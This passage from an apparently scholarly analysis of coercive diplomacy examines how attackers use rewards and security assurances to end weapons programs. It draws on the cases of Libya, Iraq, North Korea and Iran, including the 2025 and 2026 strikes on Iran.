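After the 2018 strike on Syria, American officials warned Assad that further chemical attacks could lead to more missile strikes, but they offered him nothing in return for giving up chemical weapons. An attacker that wants to end a weapons program can also offer an inducement, a reward for complying such as money, trade or diplomatic recognition.

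A reward makes compliance more attractive, and some rewards also make the attacker's promise easier to believe. In the earlier example of an attacker that doubled its forces, the target expected punishment with probability 0.95 if it defied and 0.6 if it complied. The threatened harm was 100, so the target would give up only what it valued at less than 35. Suppose the attacker adds a reward worth 30, which the target will enjoy only if it escapes punishment. The target expects a 0.4 chance of escaping if it complies, so the offer is worth 12 to it, and it will now give up anything it values at less than 47.

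Now suppose the reward consists of oil contracts with the attacker's own companies. Those companies would lose money if the attacker used force, so the target lowers its estimate of the risk after complying from 0.6 to 0.4. Complying then cuts the risk by 0.55 and the contracts are worth 18, so the target will give up anything it values at less than 73. Most of the improvement comes from the attacker's new stake in the target's survival. But this works only if the people who profit can influence the decision to attack, and if the attacker doubts that a friendlier government would offer it the same contracts.

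An attacker can also pay in stages. If the target freezes its program and gets some of its money back, it has some evidence that the attacker keeps its word before it gives up anything more. Keeping a promise not to attack is weaker evidence, because an attacker planning to strike once the program is gone would also hold off until then.

Pauly treats lifting sanctions as the end of a punishment, and therefore as part of a coercive assurance rather than a reward. The distinction helps explain why a deal worked, but in either case the target can check whether the money has arrived.

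### What an attacker can offer

| Offer | Why it may persuade | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions relief | The target can see whether money and trade return | Other disputes keep the sanctions in place, or banks stay away after they end |
| Recognition | The attacker finds it harder to call the government illegitimate | The attacker can withdraw it quickly, and it does not prevent an attack |
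| A pledge not to attack | It addresses the target's greatest fear | The attacker can break it once the program is gone |
| Step-by-step exchange | Neither side risks everything at once | The attacker can refreeze money in a day, but the target can't easily replace uranium it has shipped abroad |

Pledges not to attack have a poor reputation, largely because of Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect the borders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, Hoffman argues that the memorandum's collapse should end the use of such assurances to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

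The pledges helped persuade Ukraine to disarm. Knopf (2009), in *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation*, reports on a workshop where Sherman Garnett said that assurances had played a major role in Ukraine's decision, but only as part of a larger package that included economic incentives. A pledge can help persuade one state to disarm but, if its maker later breaks it, leave the next state with less reason to do so.

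Knopf, quoted by Bowen and Lentini, defines a security assurance as an attempt to convince another state that the sender won't harm its security or won't allow others to. The workshop found that assurances had a mixed record. Promises to defend a state, especially in a bilateral alliance, seemed to matter more than promises not to attack it, though Knopf warns that the choice of cases may explain this. States with serious security fears were the most likely to ask for assurances and the hardest to convince. Assurances worked better alongside recognition or material rewards, and were unlikely to be decisive alone. *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, says that Knopf later edited a book that applied 13 propositions about assurances to seven cases.

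### When compliance leads nowhere

In the 1970s and 1980s, other states pressed South Africa both to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that signing would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued, so they saw little to gain from it. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. South Africa eventually dismantled its bombs, but Pauly attributes this to its white leaders' unwillingness to leave them to a Black-majority government.

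Iraq, by contrast, initially had written terms for sanctions relief. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and linked sanctions to its cooperation with inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, but also destroyed the records that could have proved this. At a recorded meeting that August, Saddam Hussein complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread".

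The United States had good reason to withhold sanctions relief, since Iraq was still hiding its past weapons work. But the terms offered Iraq almost nothing for partial progress. Washington and London wanted to keep the sanctions until inspectors had verified complete disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to lift them gradually. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories, which it had resisted for two years. It expected the sanctions to end, but they stayed in place. Limited sanctions relief at that point would have given Saddam reason to think that further steps might bring more.

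In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew Iraq's weapons programs intimately, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials assumed he would reveal everything, so they moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm and steered inspectors there. Western governments mainly took the documents as evidence that Iraq was very good at lying. In 2004 the CIA concluded that the handover had been a genuine attempt to come clean.

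The United States then removed most of Iraq's remaining incentive to comply. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and spoke of a successor government. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and two months later Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing.

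Iraq's behavior in 2002 is harder to explain this way. Saddam let inspectors return that November, although he had strong reason to think President George W. Bush wanted him out of power. Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails this test. As with Iran's partial concessions in 2003, the threat may have been severe enough to make concessions worth the risk.

### Why did Libya give up its program?

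Libya also expected nothing at first in return for compliance. In the early 1990s it tentatively approached the United States about giving up its nuclear program and got little encouragement. The United States still wanted Muammar Qaddafi out of power and blamed Libya for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people.

In 1998 the United States and Britain split their demands on Libya. UN sanctions would stop if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would remain until it dealt with its weapons programs. Qaddafi feared that the trial would become a way to bring him down. According to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*, he received an assurance through the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, that the trial would not be used "to undermine the Libyan regime". After he sent the suspects in April 1999, the Security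 Council suspended its sanctions, which showed him that a concession could bring the promised relief.

Secret talks with the Americans and British began the next month, but Libya kept buying nuclear equipment. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

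In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif told British intelligence that Libya wanted to resolve the issue of its weapons. He later said his father had suspected that the West would take away his deterrent and then refuse to accept him. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts, but the Americans and British replied that Libya must disarm before they would guarantee anything.

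The two governments became more reassuring as the talks went on. They kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them. In October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but told Qaddafi privately instead of denouncing him. In November an American negotiator delivered a letter from Bush saying he personally wanted friendship. Just before Libya announced its disarmament on 19 December, Qaddafi told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he feared an American attack if he admitted having banned weapons. Blair answered that both governments would respond positively if he was explicit about the programs and about eliminating them.

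The rewards followed in stages. Washington began easing its sanctions in April 2004 and had lifted most of them by late September, by which time Libya had shipped out everything it had bought from Khan. Washington restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006. Bush and Blair had their own reason to deliver the rewards, since they wanted to present Libya as a model for other states. That incentive weakened after both men left office, and in 2011 their successors joined the intervention that helped overthrow Qaddafi.

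### Force, sanctions or diplomacy?

Vice President Dick Cheney attributed Libya's decision to force, pointing out that it came days after American troops captured Saddam. Martin Indyk, who had led the American side in the first secret talks, replied that Libya had offered to end its weapons programs in May 1999, long before the invasion of Iraq. Both men were defending their own administrations.

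Jentleson and Whytock compare three periods of American pressure on Libya. In the 1980s the Reagan administration relied on American sanctions and force, including air strikes in 1986, but Libya went on supporting terrorism and seeking weapons. From 1989 to 1998 a broader sanctions campaign through the UN had mixed results. Libya gave way only after 1999, when the United States combined threats and sanctions with direct talks and repeatedly said that it wanted a change of policy, not of regime. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor, but probably not the most important one.

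Sanctions mattered because American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, which needed their technology to modernize. But Libya was not desperate, since its oil revenue rose from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003. Qaddafi also faced an Islamist revolt, and some of his officials wanted foreign investment. These officials saw the reward as a way to keep the regime in power.

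The timing counts against Cheney's argument about Saddam's capture. Pauly points out that Libya had handed over its nuclear warhead designs in early December, before the capture, and that Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for more assurance. The invasion itself is harder to dismiss as a cause. Nobody tested the 1999 offer, because Washington put Lockerbie first, and Libya's later purchases suggest that it wanted to keep the option of a weapons program. Fear of invasion may have made Qaddafi want a deal in 2003, and the assurances and rewards then gave him one he could accept.

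### Iran's deal and its collapse

Britain, France and Germany offered Iran trade between 2003 and 2005, but they couldn't deliver what it wanted most. The United States stayed out of the talks and could still punish Iran whatever they agreed. The United States joined a new offer in 2006 but refused to discuss a promise not to attack, with Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice saying that "security assurances are not on the table."

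A friendlier tone alone did not help. President Obama wrote to Iran's supreme leader in 2009 proposing direct talks and got no reply to the proposal. Over the next few years, the United States and Europe cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system and restricted its oil trade. Iran's crude exports halved between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014.

The United States and Iran opened secret talks in Oman in 2012. In August 2013 the Americans offered to consider a small, closely monitored enrichment program, and an interim agreement followed in November. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted its more enriched stock. In return, it gained access to $7 billion of its frozen money over most of the following year. This gave each side a chance to test the other before the full agreement of July 2015. Under that deal, Iran removed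 two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections in exchange for the end of nuclear sanctions.

American officials who took part in the talks played down the enrichment offer, because everyone had understood since 2006 that Iran would keep some enrichment. But the interim agreement came only three months after the offer, so the offer may have mattered more than they suggest. It let Iran's leaders tell their public that they had kept something they had long claimed as a right.

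The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said openly that the Americans couldn't be trusted. Iran's negotiators therefore asked exactly which sanctions would end, and secured a term barring the United States from reimposing them under another label. They also asked what would happen if a Republican became president. Obama's officials had negotiated a law under which Congress could block the deal only with enough votes to override a veto. Colin Kahl, one of those officials, told Pauly that the Iranians believed other governments would restrain the United States, and that it would be the one isolated if it broke the deal.

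Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, but many foreign banks stayed away because they feared American fines. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement and restored the sanctions, although his own administration had earlier certified that Iran was complying. The other parties objected, but their companies left Iran because the United States threatened to punish those that stayed.

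The Iran nuclear deal left most of the American embargo in place, so few American companies had much to lose when Trump withdrew. Boeing, which had agreed to sell Iran 80 airliners, was an exception. European companies had a larger stake in the deal's survival but no say in his decision.

Pauly treats what followed as a natural experiment. Iran negotiated from 2013 to 2015, when its oil exports had fallen to about one million barrels a day. In 2020 they fell below half a million, but Iran expanded its program and eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent. Pauly concludes that the later pressure failed because it lacked assurance. But the comparison is imperfect because Trump had also demanded more in return for relief. His twelve demands covered Iran's missiles and foreign policy as well as its nuclear work.

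President Biden's negotiators tried to revive the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2021. They settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. The American envoy, Rob Malley, said there was "no such thing as a guarantee". An attacker might do better to offer benefits that the target can keep if the deal collapses, such as cash or equipment, but the attacker then has less to take back if the target cheats.

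### Do rewards invite blackmail?

A state that is rewarded for stopping a weapons program may start another one, or seek a second reward for the same concession. Other states may notice that having a program brings rewards. Critics of the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea made this argument. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, then secretly pursued uranium enrichment.

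One answer is to keep the reward smaller than the losses the program has brought. If sanctions have taken 80 from a target and disarming earns it 30, it is still worse off than if it had never started the program, and other states have little reason to copy it. Sanctions relief is especially suitable because it mostly restores what the target would have had without the program. A target could still collect rewards twice for the same freeze, so the attacker should save its largest rewards for steps that are hard to reverse, such as shipping out equipment. Jentleson and Whytock similarly advise against offering too little too late or too much too soon.

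Offering an inducement can also make a state look afraid to fight, which weakens its threat. President Kennedy worried about this during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 he publicly offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day, and privately promised that American missiles would leave Turkey. The administration kept that promise secret, and its officials denied it for twenty-five years.

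In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly argues that the promise not to invade mattered more than the trade. He cites Soviet records showing that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter without the trade. The promise let Khrushchev justify retreating by saying that he had saved Cuba. It didn't weaken the American threat, which would have remained in force if the missiles had stayed.

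Kennedy made his promise not to invade Cuba conditional on UN inspectors verifying the missiles' removal. Fidel Castro refused to let the inspectors in, so the promise never became a formal agreement. The United States still did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. Soviet power probably helped, because breaking the promise could have started a nuclear crisis. After Libya disarmed, it had no comparable way to punish a breach.

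### What North Korean officials say they learned

North Korean officials have said for more than twenty years that disarming invites attack. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry said the war showed that disarmament through inspections sparked war rather than averting it. In March 2011, as Western aircraft bombed Libya, a ministry spokesman said the United States had used "sweet words" about security and better relations to disarm the country before attacking it. In a January 2016 commentary, the state news agency wrote that Saddam and Qaddafi had both fallen after giving up their nuclear programs.

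Libya came up again in 2018, when Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed it as the model for a deal before Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un. Kim Kye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that it was absurd to compare his country, which already had nuclear weapons, with one that had barely begun to develop them. He added that North Korea had never expected American economic help and would not trade its weapons for it.

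These statements are public arguments for weapons that North Korea wanted anyway. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, when Libya was still receiving its rewards, so Qaddafi's fall can't explain why North Korea built one. His fall may help explain why later offers failed. At a workshop Knopf describes, John Park said that North Korea had already lost the protection promised by the Soviet Union and China, and that an American pledge not to attack had not been enough. He thought only a larger package had a chance.

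North Korea has since become less interested in any package. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un told his parliament that the world knew what the United States did to countries after they disarmed, and he ruled out trading his weapons for sanctions relief.

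## Were the limited aims stated in the June 2025 strikes on Iran believed?

Iran, unlike North Korea, was still willing to discuss limits on its nuclear program in the spring of 2025. Trump had allowed 60 days for the talks, and a sixth round was due in Muscat, Oman, on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the round never took place, as Public Radio of Armenia's *US must rule out more strikes before new talks* reports.

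Over the next eight days, American statements gave Iran's leaders little reason to trust further ones. On 15 June Trump wrote that the United States "had nothing to do with the attack on Iran", though Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* (2026) later reported that Israel had acted with his backing. On 19 June the White House suggested that he might take as long as two weeks to choose between talks and force. American bombers struck two days later. Both statements would have encouraged Iran to underestimate the threat from the United States, though neither was necessarily a lie, since American aircraft may not have joined the first attack and the bombing fell within the two weeks.

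### What the two attackers said

Netanyahu (2025) announced the first attack in the statement *Operation Rising Lion*, saying the operation would last "as many days as it takes" to remove the threat to Israel. He named the enrichment plant at Natanz, nuclear scientists and the ballistic missile program as targets. He also told Iranians that "the day of your liberation is near".

Israel's military said regime change was not its current goal. But Free Malaysia Today's *Netanyahu says regime change in Iran could be result of Israel's attacks* (2025) quotes Prime Minister Netanyahu as saying it "could certainly be the result". On 19 June he said it was not "a stated or formal goal", according to Arise News' *Regime change in Iran not Israel's goal but possible outcome, says Netanyahu*.

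The United States stated narrower aims. On the night of its own strikes, it told Iran through diplomatic channels that it planned neither further action nor regime change, according to a CBS report carried in Ammon News' *US officials*. Hegseth repeated publicly the next morning that the mission was not about regime change. Vice President JD Vance said "We're at war with Iran's nuclear program", according to Axios' *Trump administration says U.S. does not seek regime change in Iran*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had no further operations planned "right now", unless Iran attacked American interests.

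That afternoon Trump asked on social media "why wouldn't there be a Regime change???" if Iran's government could not make the country great again. Boak and Pesoli (2025), in *Trump is open to regime change in Iran*, noted that he might have been taunting an adversary. But the post was more informative than another denial would have been, because it did not obviously help a government trying to convince Iran that its aims were limited, and because Trump outranked everyone who had issued the denials.

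| | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon | Remove the nuclear and missile threats |
| Duration | "Not open ended", with nothing further planned unless Iran attacked | "As many days as it takes" |
| Targets | Three nuclear sites | Nuclear and missile sites, commanders and scientists, and later the security services |
| Iran's government | Its fall was not the aim, but Trump asked why it shouldn't happen | Its fall was not a formal goal but could be a result |
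| Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei | Trump opposed killing him, "at least not for now" | Israel would have killed him if it could have reached him |

Hegseth's statement also contained a large exception, because it gave one purpose of the strikes as the "collective self-defense of our troops and our ally, Israel" (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*). Iran and Israel had been firing at each other for nine days. If defending Israel justified American strikes, continued fighting could justify more of them, and Washington did not control when the fighting would end.

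The day after Hegseth spoke, Israel went beyond the targets it had first named. Katz (2025), the Israeli defense minister, announced attacks on "targets of the regime" in central Tehran. These included the headquarters of the Basij, a paramilitary force that suppresses protests, and Evin Prison, where Iran holds political prisoners. Human Rights Watch's *Israeli Attack on Evin Prison an Apparent War Crime* (2025) cites official Iranian figures of at least 80 dead at the prison and reports no evident military target there. Israel said it was responding to Iranian missile fire. It also bombed the access routes to the Fordo enrichment site that day, so Iran could not easily tell whether Israel had changed its aims or added to them.

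### Did Iran hear before the bombs fell?

A senior Iranian official told Amwaj Media that Washington had announced a "one-off" strike in advance, and that Iran had evacuated the sites and moved most of its enriched uranium, according to The New Arab's *US reportedly assured Iran that strikes on nuclear sites were a 'one-off'* (2025). Firstpost's *US alerted Iran before bombing nuclear sites, informed nothing further planned* (2025) cites a CNN report that Iran heard through a back channel that the strikes "would be contained".

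The Pentagon described an operation that depended on secrecy. It sent decoy bombers west over the Pacific, and General Caine said the force had kept the element of surprise throughout. The two accounts are consistent if the message gave the purpose of the strike but not its time. The Iranian official also had a reason to exaggerate the warning, because doing so made Iran look as though it had saved its program.

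A full warning would have been a strange way for an attacker to signal limited aims in Iran, because it would have defeated much of the purpose of a limited strike. The enriched uranium was among the things such an attacker most wanted to destroy, and Iran could have moved it by truck. At Shayrat in 2017, by contrast, the United States could let Assad save some jets and still punish him. A message that arrived as the bombs fell would not have made the strike on Iran less effective, and an attacker with larger aims could have sent it too.

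Iran got better evidence of limited aims over the next two days, when no more American bombers came. It also had some evidence from before the raid, when Trump vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei, according to an American official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump vetoed Israeli plan to kill Iran's supreme leader* (2025). A spokesman for Netanyahu called reports of the plan fake. If the veto was real, Trump gave up a chance that an attacker seeking regime change would have wanted. But the administration opposed the plan because it feared a wider war, and that fear could fade. Atlas News' *Iran's Khamenei says he won't surrender, defies Trump's call* (2025) quotes Trump writing on 17 June that the United States would not kill Khamenei, "at least not for now".

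### What Iran said and did

On 23 June Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid* reports that Iran warned Qatar and the United States first, and said it had fired as many missiles as the number of bombs dropped on its nuclear sites. American and partner forces shot down 13 and let the last one land harmlessly. The Associated Press's *Iran says missile attack matched number of US bombs* took the matching number as a sign that Iran probably wanted to de-escalate. Iran also said it chose the base because it was away from populated areas.

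Iran was, in effect, also giving an assurance that its aims were limited. Trump accepted that Iran's attack was limited but called it a "very weak response". The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) records that Iran then agreed to a ceasefire that the United States proposed and Qatar mediated.

Iran's leaders did not sound reassured. According to Iran International, Khamenei said on 26 June that "It's no longer about enrichment or missiles" and that Washington wanted Iran's surrender. He was answering Trump's earlier demand that Iran surrender, and he had a domestic reason to present the war as a struggle for national survival. Two months later he was still accusing the United States of trying to subjugate the Islamic Republic. Iran International's *Khamenei pours cold water on US talks, doubles down on enrichment* (2025) reports that he ruled out talks with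 the United States on 23 September.

His deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, confirmed in the BBC's *US must rule out more strikes before new talks* that mediators had passed on Washington's message that it did not seek regime change by targeting Khamenei. He did not call the message false, but he complained that Washington had not said whether it would attack again during talks, and he said that Iran had to be careful "not to be surprised again".

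According to the BBC, Trump said that he would "absolutely" consider another attack if intelligence showed that Iran could enrich uranium to a worrying level. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could resume enrichment in "a matter of months". So even Iranians who believed that the June raid was over had reason to expect another one.

Iran's parliament also moved to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, accusing it of siding with Israel and the United States. The move is understandable, since inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets. But it left Iran less able to prove it was not rebuilding, which mattered because the American threat depended on what intelligence agencies thought Iran was doing.

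### Why did Iran hold back?

Iran's restraint toward the United States is consistent with its leaders believing the American assurance of limited aims. After receiving it, they retaliated in a way that did not invite further strikes, and they accepted the ceasefire. They fired repeatedly at Israel, whose leaders spoke of the regime's fall, but only once at the United States.

But Iran's weakness would also explain much of this. Israel had destroyed about 40 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles by the end of the war, and Iran's air defenses apparently never detected the American bombers. A government in that position might avoid provoking the United States whatever it thought of American intentions.

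Iran's response in February 2026 is a rough test of whether weakness explains its restraint in June 2025. Iran was probably not much stronger by then. According to the Institute for the Study of War, its air defenses were still badly degraded and its missile barrages against Israel were smaller than in June. Yet on the first day of the February war it reportedly launched 170 ballistic missiles at Israel and American bases, and it attacked bases in six countries. Its drones hit an airport in Kuwait and a hotel in Dubai. Weakness alone therefore does not explain Iran's restraint in June. Its leaders more likely held back because they could still preserve their government by doing so.

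The attacks differed in scale, however, which weakens this comparison. In June 2025 the United States used about 75 weapons against three sites. In 2026 American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours. A government that answered each attack in proportion would also have done far more the second time.

Iran may also have been buying time. After the ceasefire it made rebuilding its missiles a priority, and by December it had about 2,000 that could probably reach Israel, according to an Israeli journalist cited by the institute. Netanyahu went further in March 2026, saying that Iran had begun building underground bunkers that would have made its nuclear and missile programs "immune within months", as quoted in Jewish Insider's *Iranian missile kills two in central Israel as war continues* (2026). He was justifying a war he had just started, which is a reason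 to treat his timetable with some caution.

Iran's rebuilding does not show that it disbelieved the June assurance. A government that believed the Americans had finished for now, but expected them to attack again, would have accepted the ceasefire and then rebuilt. Takht-Ravanchi's remarks suggest that at least some Iranian officials thought this way. Khamenei's private view is harder to judge, because his public statements served other purposes.

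### From ceasefire to war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the June 2025 strikes. Several of the dates below come from *All the President's men*, a reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues based largely on anonymous interviews.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Netanyahu sets the goal of killing Khamenei and does not at first tell Washington |
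| December 2025 | Netanyahu asks Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites; mass protests begin in Iran |
| 3 January 2026 | American forces capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro |
| 14 January | Netanyahu asks Trump to delay any strike until Israel's defenses are ready |
| 11 February | Netanyahu argues in the White House that a joint war could bring down the Iranian government |
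| 18 February | Caine presents options ranging from a limited strike to a campaign to topple the government |
| 26 February | American and Iranian negotiators meet in Geneva |
| 27 February | Trump orders the attack |
| 28 February | The attack begins and Khamenei is killed |

The February talks gave the United States time to finish its largest military build-up in the Middle East in a generation. The White House insisted the talks were not just for show, and Senator Lindsey Graham, who supported the war, thought Trump had wanted diplomacy to work. Barbara Leaf, a former American diplomat, thought the attack was always coming. She pointed out that Trump had sent a second carrier group during the talks, which she considered unnecessary for bargaining.

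The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said on 21 February that Trump was curious why Iran had not "capitulated" with so much naval power nearby. Pauly's assurance dilemma suggests that the fleet made the threat believable, but that after the June strikes Iran had little reason to think the fleet would leave if Iran capitulated. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly said that the administration seemed not to have learned how much of the diplomacy before 2015 had gone into solving this problem.

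The American demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely may have been the larger obstacle. The United States offered free nuclear fuel in return, but Iran refused and presented a seven-page plan with proposed enrichment levels. A government that valued enrichment enough would have rejected the American offer even if it trusted every promise attached to it. Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, told the president that a deal might be possible but would take months.

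Trump then announced aims that went well beyond enrichment. He wanted to destroy Iran's missile program and navy, and told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." He said this would probably be their only chance for generations (Melley 2026, *American, Israeli strike on Iran came 2 days after latest talks*). Netanyahu said the aim was to end "the threat from the Ayatollah regime" (PBS News, *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks*).

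American aims were less settled than these speeches suggest. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026), a New York Times account of the White House meetings, reports that the CIA director called Netanyahu's plan for regime change "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", and "their" could have meant the Israelis or the Iranian people. On 26 February Rubio advised against a war for regime change but in favor of one to destroy Iran's missiles. Within days officials were again saying the war was about Iran's missiles, its navy, nuclear weapons and its armed allies. In June Washington signed a memorandum with the government it had urged Iranians to replace.

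### Was the June assurance false?

Axios reports that in March 2026 Iranian officials told mediators that Trump had tricked them twice and that "we don't want to be fooled again". Both attacks had come while Iran was expecting another round of talks, so their complaint about the talks is strong. But that does not show that Washington's separate promise about the June raid was false when it was made.

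Suppose an observer thought there was a 70% chance that the June assurance was sincere. Suppose also that a sincere attacker has a 30% chance of starting a wider war within eight months, because circumstances change, and an insincere one has an 80% chance. Once the war begins, the chance that the assurance was sincere falls to about 47%, so the war is evidence of deception but leaves sincerity and deception almost equally likely.

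The events in between suggest that the aims stated in June were sincere. The United States stopped in June while it was winning, although a shortage of missile interceptors may have made stopping more attractive. In mid-January it had no aircraft carriers in the region. The administration also needed more persuading than it would have if it had meant all along to overthrow the Iranian government. Netanyahu spent months pressing Trump to attack, and even in mid-February Trump was leaning toward a smaller strike, with a larger one to follow if Iran did not give up enrichment. Vance, who had said in June that America was at war only with a nuclear program, helped change Trump's mind by arguing that any attack should "go big and go fast".

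Since June, the capture of Maduro without any American deaths had made Trump more confident in what his forces could do. Protests had made the Iranian government look vulnerable, and Iran had been replacing its missiles. According to the New York Times, Iran's "tepid response" to the June bombing had also strengthened Trump's belief that a war would be quick.

That last change is troubling for the theory of assurances, because Iran held back, as an assurance is meant to make a target do, and its restraint helped persuade Trump that a larger attack would not be very dangerous. This seems to strengthen Sechser's argument that targets resist partly to discourage later demands. But Iran could not have known whether a heavier reply in June would deter Trump or bring on the larger war at once.

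The June promise did little to restrain the White House when it decided on war. At the final meeting, the communications director, Steven Cheung, pointed out that the plans contradicted what the administration had said since June, and that it would have to explain eight months of insisting it had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. He was concerned about how the war would look to Americans, and he told Trump that whatever the president decided would be right. This is roughly what one would expect given the weak evidence for audience costs.

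Washington's sincerity mattered less to Iran than the chance of another attack. With the figures above, the chance of a wider war within eight months was 45 percent. Proof in June that Washington was completely sincere would have lowered it only to 30 percent. To lower it further, Washington would have had to make it harder for itself to change its mind, and neither the private messages nor Hegseth's statement did that.

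The loss of trust also affected later promises. In *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not*, published in April 2026, the columnist Bobby Ghosh argued that Iran no longer doubted American threats, but doubted that it would get the promised relief if it complied. The United States still gave Iran narrower assurances. In June 2026, with American jets already in the air, it told Iran that strikes in response to the loss of an Apache helicopter would hit only military sites (Yu, 2026, *U.S. Informed Iran of 'Military-Only' Strikes Before Airstrikes*). Iran could check by morning whether this was true, so the assurance was useful even if Iran did not trust Trump.

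### One attacker's promise, two attackers' bombs

Even a sincere and lasting American promise would not have assured Iran that Israel would stop too. Suppose Iran put the chance that the United States would stop at 0.9 and the chance that Israel would stop at 0.4. If the two decisions were independent, the chance that both would stop would be 0.36. Certainty that the United States would stop would raise it only to 0.4.

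The American and Israeli decisions were not independent. An American promise would be worth more to Iran if Washington could restrain Israel, and less if Israel could draw Washington in. If a sincere United States would join half the wars that Israel continued, the chance that the Americans would stay out would fall from 0.9 to 0.63, even with no change in their own aims.

In June 2025, Iran had evidence both that the aims of the strikes were limited and that they were not. Trump blocked the plan to kill Khamenei and got Israel to accept a ceasefire. But on 26 June Katz said that Israel would have killed Khamenei if he had been "in our sights", according to Al Arabiya's *Khamenei avoided assassination by going underground, Israel says* (2025). Katz also claimed that Trump had given Israel a "green light" to strike again if Iran resumed its nuclear work, as The Tribune's *We wanted to eliminate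 Khamenei, but there was no operational opportunity* reports. If Katz was right on both points, Khamenei's bunker had protected him more than the American veto had.

By February 2026, Israel's intentions had become an argument for American action. Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel was determined to strike and that Iran would hit American bases in response, so the United States might as well join from the start. Trump told the commentator Tucker Carlson that he had no choice but to join. Some Democrats objected that this let Netanyahu set American policy. The Times of Israel's *Katz* reports an interview in which Katz denied that either country had dragged the other into war. Rubio may have been using Israel as an excuse for something Trump already wanted, but Iran could not be sure of that either.

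When two states attack together, one can also keep the letter of its promise by leaving the attacks it ruled out to the other. On the first day, a US official said that American strikes concentrated on missiles while Israel also targeted senior officials. Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei after the CIA told Israel where he would be. An American promise not to bomb him would not have protected him unless it also barred the US from sharing such intelligence.

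The division continued after Washington decided it wanted a settlement. The Nightly's *US warned Iran about Israel's aims to assassinate leaders* reports that Trump complained in March 2026 that Israel had "wiped out everybody" he might negotiate with, and that by early July American officials had tried to warn Iran that Israel might kill its remaining negotiators. When Washington later proposed secret talks in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, Iranian officials worried that Israel would assassinate them there or on the road. Axios' *Inside Trump's secret backchannel to Iran's Revolutionary Guard* (2026) reports that the meeting never took place.

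## Can third parties vouch for an attacker's limits?

A target that doesn't trust an attacker may trust a third party acting as a messenger, a mandate-giver or a guarantor. A messenger relays statements between the two sides, as the Indian ambassador K. M. Panikkar did for China in 1950. Even an honest messenger vouches only that the statements are the attacker's. A mandate-giver, usually the UN Security Council, defines what the attacker may do. A guarantor stakes its own power or standing on the promise, and has to act or bear a loss if the attacker breaks it.

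### What the Security Council's approval can reveal

In *Channels of Power* (2009), a study of American policy toward Iraq, the political scientist Alexander Thompson asks why a state strong enough to fight alone would go to the Security Council first. Going there takes time, exposes the state's plans and lets others attach conditions. Thompson argues that accepting these constraints shows other leaders that the state's aims are limited. Foreign publics also take the Council's approval as a sign that the war will probably have tolerable consequences, so their governments can support it more easily.

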